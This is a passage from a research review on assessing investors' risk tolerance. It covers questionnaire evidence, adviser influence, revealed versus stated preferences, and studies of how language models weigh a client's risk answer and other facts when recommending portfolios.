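Even a perfect measure of risk tolerance might fail to identify the investors who will sell in a crash, because their perception of risk can change while their tolerance stays the same. An adviser may also talk a nervous client out of selling. Guillemette and colleagues cite research in which people with a financial planner were more likely to keep their portfolios through a recession, though it was unclear whether the planners had chosen better portfolios or calmed their clients.

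### The 15% claim, and what advisers do with the answers

Critics often repeat the claim that questionnaires explain less than 15% of the differences in how much investors hold in risky assets. The figure appears in the summary of Klement's paper and is based on a result of 13.1% from a study of Canadian financial advisers' clients. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) reported that result.

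The 13.1% figure is the share of variation explained by everything the researchers knew about the clients: risk tolerance, age, sex, income, wealth, occupation, financial knowledge and time horizon. It also partly reflects how advisers respond to clients, because advisers helped to choose the portfolios. The figure is equivalent to a correlation of 0.36, just inside the range that Grable's guidelines count as useful, but the risk answer alone would have a lower correlation.

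The averages make the questionnaires look even better. The least risk-tolerant clients held an average of 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant held 80%. This is compatible with the 13% because clients who gave the same answer varied widely around these averages.

Much of the variation in clients' share of risky assets came from their advisers. When Foerster and colleagues accounted for each client's adviser, the share of variation they could explain rose from 13% to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's share of risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

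Cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, so the researchers looked at clients who had changed advisers, which let them separate the client's lasting habits from the adviser's. The client's identity alone explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45%. The best predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own portfolio. In the version published in 2017, Foerster and colleagues again concluded that advisers strongly influence their clients' portfolios but do little to tailor them.

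Algorithms' recommendations differ at least as much, even though algorithms have no portfolios of their own to copy. For *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, Boreiko and Massarotti (2020) entered the same three invented investors into 53 American and German robo-advisers. All three were 48-year-old men with the same income who were saving for retirement and would invest for three to five years.

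| Investor | Average share of stocks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |

On average, the services clearly distinguished between the investors. But one service recommended all stocks for the conservative investor, and another recommended only 18% stocks for the aggressive investor. The investor's profile explained 28% of the variation in recommendations. The profile and features of the service, such as its country and the kinds of funds it offered, together explained 58%. Services with more stock funds on their lists recommended more stocks.

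The conservative investor was married with dependants and the aggressive one was single without any, so the 38-point gap between them is not purely a response to their attitudes to risk. A service could have ignored what the conservative investor said about risk and recommended fewer stocks because of his dependants.

The choice of firm had a similar effect in Rice's sample of questionnaires, where a client who gave the most cautious answer to every question would have received a portfolio with anywhere from 0% to 70% in stocks. Scherer and Lehner (2022) found that about 243,000 recommendations from 16 German robo-advisers did little to adapt portfolios to individual clients. The recommendations took little account of clients' expected future earnings from work or how closely those earnings were tied to the stock market.

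### How much of the criticism the answers deserve

Several steps separate a client's attitude to risk from their portfolio. The client expresses the attitude in answers, the firm turns the answers into a score, and a person or program uses the score to choose investments. Any of these steps could weaken the link between answers and holdings. If an adviser gives every client roughly the same portfolio, even valid answers will predict very little about what clients hold. Inertia can also weaken the link, since a client who would gladly take more risk may have left their pension in the default fund for 20 years because they never got round to changing it.

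Statements of willingness to take risk also agree with one another more closely than the results of behavioural tasks do, and they are much steadier over time. On average, cautious and bold clients hold very different portfolios, whether they use human advisers or robo-advisers. This suggests that the answers influence portfolios, though an individual client can't count on it.

This defence explains why good questions might still predict poorly, but it is not evidence that the questions are good. If critics must always blame weak prediction on the adviser or the client's inertia, no result could count against a questionnaire. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies test whether measures of risk preference predict real outcomes such as people's stock portfolios. The most informative test would follow people who choose their own investments and who answered the questionnaire before a crash,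 and record both how risky they thought the market was and what they sold.

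## Circumstantial evidence: what facts and past choices show about a person's wishes

An adviser who doubts a client's answer about risk still knows a lot about the client. Suppose the cautious client is 34, has a steady salary, and keeps all $37,000 in a savings account. The adviser can learn something from each of these facts, but not necessarily how much risk the client is willing to take.

| Evidence | What it shows fairly directly | Why it is weaker evidence of willingness |
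|---|---|---|
| Income, debts and savings | How large a loss the client could absorb | People with the same finances differ in attitude |
| Years until they need the money | Whether markets have time to recover | A client with 30 years may still hate losses |
| Savings held in cash | What the client owns today | Habit, a default, an earlier adviser or a mistaken belief may have put it there |
| Selling in the last crash | How the client acted under stress | They may have needed the money, or panicked |
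| Age or sex | How similar people tend to answer | This client may be unlike them |

### Facts about a client's finances

InvestmentNews' *What we talk about when we talk about risk profiles* notes that an adviser can calculate a client's capacity for risk from financial statements and the time horizon, but can measure tolerance only when the client is calm. The capacity calculation is simple arithmetic, such as how many years of withdrawals the bold client would lose in a crash. In Financial Planning's *Risky Business*, the researchers Britt and Grable say that planners' most common error is judging tolerance by the time horizon alone.

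The facts have some bearing on willingness. In the US panel, Bakshi and colleagues found that age, education, income, net worth and financial assets together predicted 21% of the variation in the risk answer. A person's own answer two years earlier predicts only slightly more, 22% (the square of the 0.47 retest correlation). An adviser who used the five facts to guess which of two strangers would give the bolder answer would be right about two times in three.

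Part of the variation is noise, which no fact about the client could predict. If 47% of the variation comes from attitudes and the noise is unrelated to the facts, then the facts account for 0.21 ÷ 0.47, or 45%, of the variation in attitudes. The other 55% is variation among people with the same facts. Attitudes among 34-year-olds with the cautious client's education and finances would therefore be spread about three quarters as widely as in the whole population, so it would not be strange for one of them to really want no risk.

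Even the 45% may overstate what the facts show about willingness. The survey asks what risks people are willing to take, and many probably consider what they can afford before they answer. A wealthy person who chooses "above-average risks" because the loss wouldn't hurt them is partly reporting their capacity. The facts would then predict the answer because it partly reflects capacity, and the percentage doesn't show how much of the link comes from this.

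### How well advisers guess

Many advisers rely on their own judgement of the client instead. Britt and Grable polled 14 planners and found that only a third used an established scale or questionnaire. Yet Roszkowski and Grable had found in 2005 that a typical planner would be more accurate if they assumed every client had average risk tolerance. In another of their studies, undergraduates were almost as accurate as planners who had only visual cues and a casual knowledge of the client.

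It may seem odd that an informed guess could be worse than no guess. Suppose planners' guesses are right on average and vary as much from client to client as true tolerance does. If V is the variance of true tolerance and *r* is the correlation between guesses and the truth, the average squared errors are:

error from assuming the average = V

error from guessing = 2 × V × (1 − *r*)

Guessing is better than treating every client as average only if *r* is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, the planner has noticed real differences between clients but exaggerates them, so the squared error is 20% larger than if they had assumed everyone was average.

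Clients often judge their own risk tolerance better than planners do. *Risk Tolerance Estimation Bias* (Grable, McGill and Britt, 2009) reports that in the 2005 study, clients' estimates of their own tolerance correlated at 0.77 with their scores on a tested scale, compared with 0.63 for planners estimating their own. These figures slightly overstate how well people know themselves, because the estimate and the score both come from what the same person said about themselves. Roszkowski and Grable thought people erred by giving too much weight to factors such as demographic profile, and concluded that computer programs can outperform human judges.

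Planners can also influence the answers clients give. Britt and Grable describe research in which men reported the lowest tolerance when a man interviewed them, while women reported more tolerance to a man than to a woman or on a questionnaire. A research summary from CFA Institute (2018) also reports that business students and wealth managers acting as advisers overestimated how similar their clients' preferences were to their own. This may be one reason why, in Canada, an adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of their clients' portfolios.

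### Why a past choice may not show a preference

A client's past choices seem to be better evidence than a planner's impression, because the client's own money was at stake. Economists call the tastes that would explain a person's choices their revealed preferences. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes these from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It describes five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and choices between now and later.

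Passive choices offer the clearest evidence that what people do may not reflect what they want. At four American companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. After the companies began enrolling everyone who did not opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. So many workers' wishes probably didn't change along with the form. If the cautious client's money is in cash because an employer's plan put it there, the account reflects the employer's choice rather than the client's.

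People also stay with defaults they say are wrong for them. Two thirds of the employees surveyed at one company thought they were saving too little. A third of this group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

Beshears and colleagues explain such delays with the example of a person who gives everything after today half the weight of today. The person faces a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 a little later. A month ahead, the effort and the benefit both count half, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the person plans to do it. On the day itself, the effort counts in full and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they put it off. The plan and the delay reveal opposite preferences, and choosing between them requires an assumption about which one matters. Someone who has meant for years to move their savings out of cash may be in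 this position.

Complexity can affect a portfolio too. American workplace plans with ten more funds on the menu had 3.3 percentage points less in stocks. People normally learn from their mistakes, and paying a credit card fee makes a customer a third less likely to pay it again the next month. But a person saves for retirement only once, and learns too late whether they saved enough. Marketing can also sway people who know what they want. For example, funds that track the same index of 500 large American companies charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten.

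A choice can even suggest the opposite of what a person wants. American workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. A client with everything in their employer's stock may therefore seem bold but be a cautious person who wrongly believes it is the safer option. A portfolio can also mislead if it reflects an earlier adviser's taste.

Selling in a crash is also ambiguous evidence of what a client wants. InvestmentNews distinguishes risk tolerance from composure, which is how a person reacts when markets are turbulent, and argues that composure can be measured only when the person is emotionally aroused. A client who sold everything in the last crash showed little composure. That matters for the portfolio, because a plan is bad if the client abandons it halfway, but it doesn't show that the client was lying or mistaken when they calmly said they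 would accept losses.

Beshears and colleagues want economists to keep using behaviour as evidence of people's interests, and they propose six ways to do it. One is to build a model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes. Another is to average many people's choices so that errors cancel out, though this fails if the people want different things and is little help with a single client. The other four are easier for an adviser to use. They give more weight to choices that people had to make actively, choices made after long experience, choices made by people who understand the options, and what people report about their own goals. Beshears and colleagues think it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering that person's own view.

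By those standards, holding cash is good evidence that a client is cautious if they once owned a stock fund, saw it fall, read about how such funds recover and then deliberately moved to a savings account, but poor evidence if they have never opened a letter from their pension provider.

### Choices against written instructions

In a laboratory, researchers can remove most of these rival explanations and compare people's choices directly with their words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times. The participants then wrote instructions in their own words for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and they had a reason to write well because their bonus might depend on the agent's choices.

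Finally, the participants made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each person's first 13 choices, and gave another agent only the written instructions. They counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs of lotteries | 68% |
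| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It looks larger when compared with the 65% achieved by an agent that knew nothing, because the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose common departures from standard economic theory. Easy pairs were less useful because one lottery was plainly better and nearly everyone chose it.

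The participants seem to have struggled mainly to put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546 and predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Written instructions can evidently convey these preferences, at least when someone has worked out what they are.

The choices predicted better for 46% of people, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The choices had the largest advantage for people who departed most from standard theory, for example by preferring a sure prize to a gamble but switching to the gamble when both became equally less likely to pay out. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. For people with no reversals, the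 two agents did about equally well. People whose tastes don't follow a simple rule may be able to show them through choices but not write them down.

People were also bad at telling which agent would serve them better. Each participant had to hand their decisions to one of the two. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most chose the agent they thought was better, but they were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't decide whether to go by a client's words or their record just by asking the client.

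Ellis and Huang also found that the two Claude agents predicted different choices in 25% of cases. In these conflicts between the two sources, a Claude agent that had both the choices and the instructions followed the instructions 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts.

There were only two lotteries to choose from, so when the predictions conflicted, one of them had to be right. The agent with the choices came out three points ahead overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of the conflicts and the instructions in about 44%. Claude therefore leaned towards the less accurate source. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects Anthropic's training, which they say prioritizes a user's stated goals. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

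The experiment tested past choices under nearly ideal conditions. Participants chose actively and alone, with no default or adviser, and the choices to be predicted came within the same half-hour and closely resembled the earlier ones. None of these conditions holds for a client's portfolio. The result also shows only that choices between lotteries predict later choices between lotteries, so it doesn't justify using lottery games to test investors.

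Another problem is that the experiment treats whatever the person chose later as correct. If someone misjudges small probabilities in both rounds, an agent that copies the misjudgement counts as correct, though the person might be grateful to an agent that avoided it.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and the way the person turns wants into actions, which they call a planner:

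behaviour = planner(wants)

An observer sees only the behaviour. For any wants at all, there is some planner that would turn them into exactly that behaviour. The cautious client's savings account fits each of these readings:

| What the client wants | How they pursue it |
|---|---|
| Savings that never fall | Competently |
| $500,000 at retirement | Badly, because they believe a stock fund could go to zero overnight |
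| Nothing in particular | By habit, leaving money wherever it lands |
| To make the worst possible use of their money | Perversely, by always doing the opposite of what would achieve it |

The top row explains the cash as a preference, and the next row explains it as a mistake. Ten more years of bank statements would not show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many explanations would still fit even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

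Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a description of the wants and the planner. By this measure, some absurd readings count as simple. "The client wants to do exactly what they do" needs little more than a record of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives a reading about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. A realistic account is long because it has to specify how much the client fears losses, how far they overrate the danger of a wipeout and how often they put things off. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity would therefore count against the realistic account, though they offer this step as a conjecture.

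People still infer one another's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Nearly everyone would immediately reject the perverse reading of the savings account. Most would also agree that disliking losses is a preference and that expecting a broad fund to vanish overnight is an error. The conditions that Beshears and colleagues list are also normative assumptions, since they specify when to treat a choice as a possible mistake.

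The result therefore shows that wishes can't be inferred from behaviour without assumptions, but a few modest ones may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a promising early attempt, in which a program starts from the assumption that people are roughly rational and then adjusts for the systematic errors it finds. For the cautious client, an adviser could assume that people want to know when a belief about money is false, and then show the client how much a broad fund lost in its worst years. If the client understands the figures and still prefers cash, it becomes more likely that the preference is a matter of taste.

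Answering a question is also behaviour, so interpreting a stated answer requires assumptions too. An adviser who takes the cautious client at their word assumes that people mostly know what they want and mean what they say. This assumption is milder than most, but the evidence on noise shows that it isn't always true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

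Developers are already building assistants that infer motives. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns and tensions in days of computer use. If a student has a chatbot do their homework, it might infer that the student wants to learn but has taken on too much. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored its conclusions much higher for depth than those of an existing method that stays closer to observed behaviour (1.17 against −0.37). Its average accuracy score was somewhat lower (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a real sacrifice. Some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising, since explaining why someone acted takes more assumptions than describing what they did.

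### Age, sex and treating someone as an individual

Advisers make some assumptions about groups. Rollins-Koons, Ouyang and colleagues found in the Survey of Consumer Finances that married men were less risk-tolerant than single men but more risk-tolerant than women, whether single or married. Grable and colleagues cite a review of 125 studies that found strong support for a difference in risk tolerance between men and women, and moderate support for links with age, income, education and marital status.

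One objection to using such averages to infer what a client wants is that it fails to treat the client as an individual. If a man and a woman have the same finances and tick the same box, the adviser will read the woman as more cautious because of how other women have answered. Even if the averages are accurate, she did not give those answers and can't correct them.

Some uses of a personal fact avoid this objection. The cautious client is 34, so they have about 30 years before retirement, which affects how much they can afford to lose. The objection does apply to reasoning that people of 34 tend to accept risk, so this client probably does too. That inference relies on what other people of the same age prefer, and an adviser can fully consider the client's time horizon without it.

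Inferences about groups also produce more troubling errors than noise does, because the errors keep going in the same direction. Noise in a client's answers may make them look too bold one year and too cautious the next. But a woman who is bolder than most women will look more cautious than she is to every adviser who relies on the average, and repeating the assessment won't correct the error. Britt and Grable report that planners overestimate men's risk tolerance and underestimate women's, so some advisers assume a larger difference between men and women than really exists.

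Speaking up does not necessarily help either. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained men and women to pose as clients at all 65 local financial advisory firms in Hong Kong. Advisers at financial planning firms were more likely to tell women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones, which leaves a portfolio poorly diversified. Women who signalled confidence or a high tolerance for risk were especially likely to get this advice. The researchers attribute the pattern to advisers' incentives combined with statistical discrimination (judging a person by what is typical of their group) and think prejudice is an unlikely explanation.

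Defenders of group averages reply that an adviser has to assume something. An adviser who takes a noisy answer at face value assumes it contains no error, and one who treats every client as average is also judging people by a group, only a larger one. A firm also can't avoid the issue by choosing a standard portfolio for clients who express no view, because, as Beshears and colleagues point out, people tend to take a default as advice.

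The reply is correct, but some assumptions are still better than others. The five facts that predicted 21% of the variation in Americans' answers did not include sex or marital status, so an adviser can learn something from circumstances without using either. Age is a harder case, because the adviser needs it to work out the time horizon and can't easily disregard it afterwards. An adviser can also tell the client, "I've assumed you want about as much risk as most people your age." The client can then object to the assumption, which would be hidden if they saw only the resulting portfolio.

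## How language models weigh the answer against the rest of the profile

When a language model recommends a portfolio, its advice depends on how much weight it gives the client's answer compared with the rest of the profile. Nobody wrote those weights down, and the model's explanation of its advice may not reveal them. Researchers therefore estimate them by giving the model many profiles, varying the facts and recording how the advice changes.

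### Which facts drive the recommendation

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked four of OpenAI's models to build a portfolio for each client from 20 investment products. Each profile included the client's age, income, savings, debts, dependants and time horizon, and one of four levels of risk tolerance from "conservative" to "aggressive". Older people usually have more savings, which makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation depends on age or savings. Ross and Lo avoided this problem by varying the facts almost independently, though this produced some unlikely clients, such as very young people with millions in the bank.

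They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicts the recommended percentages from the profile, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. Risk tolerance had these shares of the predictive weight:

| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 22.9% |
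| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | below 29.8% |

Ross and Lo summarise the weight of risk tolerance as 57% to 88% across most models. That range fits the stock and bond allocations of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but the other two models spread the weight more evenly. For cash allocations, GPT-5.4 relied most on how much money the client had readily available. Income had very little effect on the models' choices.

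To express the imbalance as one number, Ross and Lo borrow an index that economists use to measure whether a few firms dominate a market. They square each fact's share of the weight and add up the squares:

concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The concentration would be 0.10 if ten facts had equal weight and 1 if one fact had all the weight. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78. Nearly all of that comes from risk tolerance, whose weight of 0.882 contributes 0.778 when squared.

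Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They accept that nobody knows the correct portfolio for a client. But they argue that any correct rule must consider the client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it, so a rule whose result depends almost entirely on one answer can't be correct. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a larger set of models but considered it broadly appropriate.

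The measure can also miss a rule that applies to only a few clients. Suppose an adviser follows the client's answer except when a bold client needs the money within five years, and then caps the share of stocks. The cap would protect those clients properly, but it would affect only a small part of the sample, so time horizon would get little weight on average. A low average weight for capacity therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores capacity where it matters most.

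Since many assistants can search the web, Ross and Lo also ran a version in which the models had to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before advising. When search was optional, the models almost never used it. With required search, risk tolerance's weight in GPT-4o's cash recommendations fell from 82% to 42%, but it stayed at about 75% for bonds, and in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock recommendations it rose from 54% to 63%. The figures for GPT-4o's stock recommendations are inconsistent, because the concentration index rises by 16% with search even though risk tolerance's weight falls from 88% to 81%, which should have lowered the index.

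Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. This is unsurprising, because every client faces the same interest rates and the models didn't need to look up anything about individual clients.

Newer models seem to give more weight to the time horizon. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports a test in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. Risk tolerance and time horizon had the most influence on all three models. But the models matched these facts to portfolios differently, so the advice also depended on which company's model gave it.

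*One Advisor for the Whole World?* tested leading models on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's local language. The models did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it. Their advice was nearly the same across countries, although their explanations referred to local conditions. A client who wants to take risks and reads "because you retire in two years" in a model's explanation therefore can't be sure that the retirement date changed the recommendation.

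### Changing only the risk answer

A more direct test is to change only the answer. Bakshi and colleagues made two profiles for each of 800 households from the Federal Reserve's panel. One contained the person's 2007 answer about risk, and the other contained their 2009 answer. Both kept age, education, income and wealth at their 2007 values. The difference between the two recommendations shows how much the person's inconsistency changes the advice.

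| Model | Average swing | Swing where the answer changed | Change when the same prompt ran twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

All figures are in percentage points of the recommended stock share. The average swing includes households that gave the same answer twice, so it is much smaller than the swing among households whose answer changed. Depending on the model, the recommended share would have moved by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of all households.

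The last column rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models' advice varies at random. Bakshi and colleagues also tried telling the model that it had to act in the client's best interest, having the client describe themselves in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. None of these three wordings changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points.

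Household portfolios offer a rough way to judge whether a swing of this size is too large. Otherwise similar households that differ by one step on the four-statement question differ by 10.4 points in the share of their financial assets held in stocks. A one-step change moved the models' advice by 19.5 to 28.5 points, about two to three times as much. Bakshi and colleagues don't base any conclusion on this comparison, because households are slow to rearrange their money and a good adviser might rightly recommend larger differences than people arrange for themselves. They also compare the swings with what the models would recommend if they gave the answer less weight to account for its noise, but that comparison needs further assumptions.

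### Young clients and the two ends of the scale

Bakshi and colleagues also took 100 households from the 2022 survey and asked the models about each one 11 times, once for every answer from 0 to 10 on the newer risk question. This shows whether a client's circumstances matter more at some answers than at others, which Ross and Lo's average weights could not show.

The other details in the profile matter far more for clients who say they want more risk. At an answer of 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 or over. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 clients, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon. Age thus limited the recommended share of stocks at an answer of 10, but no detail in the profile raised it at 0 in those two models. This resembles CFA Institute's view of risk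 capacity as a ceiling.

The ceiling may still be too high for some people. At 55%, the bold client would hold slightly more in stocks than they would with the half-and-half portfolio, which could lose them three years of withdrawals in a crash. They would also hold more than twice what the MFDA's form would allow.

Because the models cap older clients' stocks, the answer can change the advice more for younger clients. Each point on the answer scale shifted the recommendation by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people also changed their answers more often: 53% of those under 40 did so between 2007 and 2009, compared with 34% of the over-60s. Together, these differences made the advice swing by an average of 20.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and 10.0 for the oldest group. When a client under 40 moved by one statement, the advice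 moved by about 32 percentage points. For the cautious client, who is 34 and went from "average" risks to none, that would mean taking almost $12,000 of their $37,000 out of stocks.

Poorer households also had larger swings, at 17.1 points for the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 for the top third. Most of this gap disappears after controlling for age, income and education, since the poorer households were also younger. The sample left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so it can't show how the poorest people fare.

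These results don't measure harm, because Bakshi and colleagues recorded recommendations, not what happened to anybody's savings, and they don't know which of a household's two recommendations was better. The models also had to reply immediately with a single number. A deployed assistant could discuss the answer with the client, and its advice might then change less, or more if it relied too heavily on the client's latest statement.

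### Human advisers respond less to the answer, partly for bad reasons

The swings also don't show that models advise worse than people do. Any adviser who ties a portfolio closely to one noisy answer will pass on the noise, so the comparison depends on whether human advisers tie it as closely as models do.

Language models seem not to weigh a client's stated risk tolerance against the rest of the profile. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Rumpf, Haliassos and two co-authors, in which one language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to a client's declared risk tolerance as the advice of professionals and laypeople. An earlier study by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, suggests one reason for the difference. In it, professionals and laypeople recommended how much of an invented investor's money to put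 in risky assets. Both groups responded sensibly to the investor's characteristics, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. An adviser who partly recommends their own portfolio will give steady advice even when a client's answers change, for reasons unrelated to the client.

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared people and models on the same cases. For each of ten invented wealthy clients, 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe picked one of seven portfolios, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). Their choices averaged 3.68. Advisers with more stocks in their own portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest options.

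ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then assessed the same clients, with or without a description of a human adviser in the prompt. When the prompt described the adviser and their investments, Gemini's recommendations leaned strongly towards the adviser's own portfolio, while ChatGPT's showed almost no such effect. When Baeckström and Matkovskyy removed the description, Gemini's recommendations no longer leaned that way but became even more cautious, at more than a full step below the human average. Without the description, ChatGPT's recommendations were only 0.19 of a step below that average.

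The published version covers nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most set-ups bunched clients into safer portfolios and responded less than the advisers did to differences in clients' circumstances. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them. Under the most cautious set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. An adviser's typical fee of 1% a year would cancel out nearly all of that difference.

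Models were more sensitive than people in one experiment and less sensitive in the other, but the two experiments measured responses to different things. Rumpf and colleagues varied what the client said about risk. Baeckström and Matkovskyy described each client's age, wealth, income, experience and lifestyle, and the adviser had to judge the client's attitude to risk from those details. Models may rely heavily on a plain statement of risk tolerance when there is one and default to a moderately cautious position when there isn't. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing otherwise identical cases with and without the statement.

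The University of Zurich (2025) describes an older study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored ten clients 16 times each. Their scores did not differ significantly from bankers' scores in about half of the cases. The bankers' scores varied more, while the chatbots applied general rules and often missed details specific to a client.

### When people write their own prompts

These experiments used tidy profiles written by researchers, but real users decide what to mention, and many won't describe their risk tolerance. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. They fed these prompts to GPT-5.2, filling in the details of simulated people, and followed each simulated person's savings through life.

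The advice improved on what most people were doing, recommending larger emergency savings and more money in diversified stock funds. But it recommended a lower share of stocks for prompts written by women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added a line such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two thirds of the gap remained when men's and women's prompts carried the same label, so that part came from differences in what they had written. The other third came from the label alone, as the same prompt led to a higher recommended share of stocks when it was labeled as a man's.

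Women may have written more often about safety because they wanted it, and an adviser should respond to that. But they may only have phrased the same wish more cautiously, in which case the model's advice reflected their writing style rather than a preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The effect of the label is harder to defend, because it means using a client's sex as evidence of what she wants after she has already explained it. Adding a label for race left the advice essentially unchanged.

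*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found no significant effect of gender in three other models. Its profiles always stated the investor's risk tolerance, which may have left the models less to infer. Its three portfolios were also broad, which could have hidden small differences.

Modest differences in financial advice add up over a lifetime. Simulated people who followed the advice given in response to men's prompts had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who followed the advice given in response to women's. The gap was similar whether people had high or low financial literacy, and whether or not they had used AI for financial guidance before.

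### Conflicting wishes in a conversation

An assistant that talks with a client can learn about wishes that forms don't cover, but it has to interpret what the client says. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university and gave each of them an investor to play, described in a short story that included three investment preferences. The assistant, a small model (Llama-3.1 8B), asked questions until it seemed to have enough information and then summarised what the investor wanted. For comparison, a human expert did the same job in a few conversations.

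| Investor in the story | Preferences the expert identified | Preferences the assistant identified |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Wants steady income, dislikes risk | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the assistant learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. The participants were partly at fault. Some confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and others contradicted themselves. An example is an investor who likes companies that sell non-essential goods but also asks for stocks that hold up in a recession, when people cut back on those goods. The expert seems to have handled these problems better, but the comparison is rough because there were only three conversations per story.

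When investors were unsure or contradicted themselves, the assistant was more likely to record a preference they had not expressed, because other parts of the conversation outweighed their own statement. Almost the reverse happens with a tidy profile, where the stated answer dominates. In both cases the client never learns of the conflict. Takayanagi and colleagues propose adding a step to detect contradictions. Bakshi and colleagues' seven models did well when the client answered a follow-up question clearly, but that answer was scripted, and the investors described here were often unclear.

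After the first conversation, participants discussed four stocks with the assistant and ranked them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same investor. The average correlation was 0.11 when the assistant had no information about the investor's preferences, 0.48 when it had identified more than half of them, and −0.23 when it had identified half or fewer. In the last case, participants ranked the stocks worse than they did with an assistant that had no information. This may be partly because some participants misread the story, which would lead them both to give the assistant wrong information and to rank the stocks badly.

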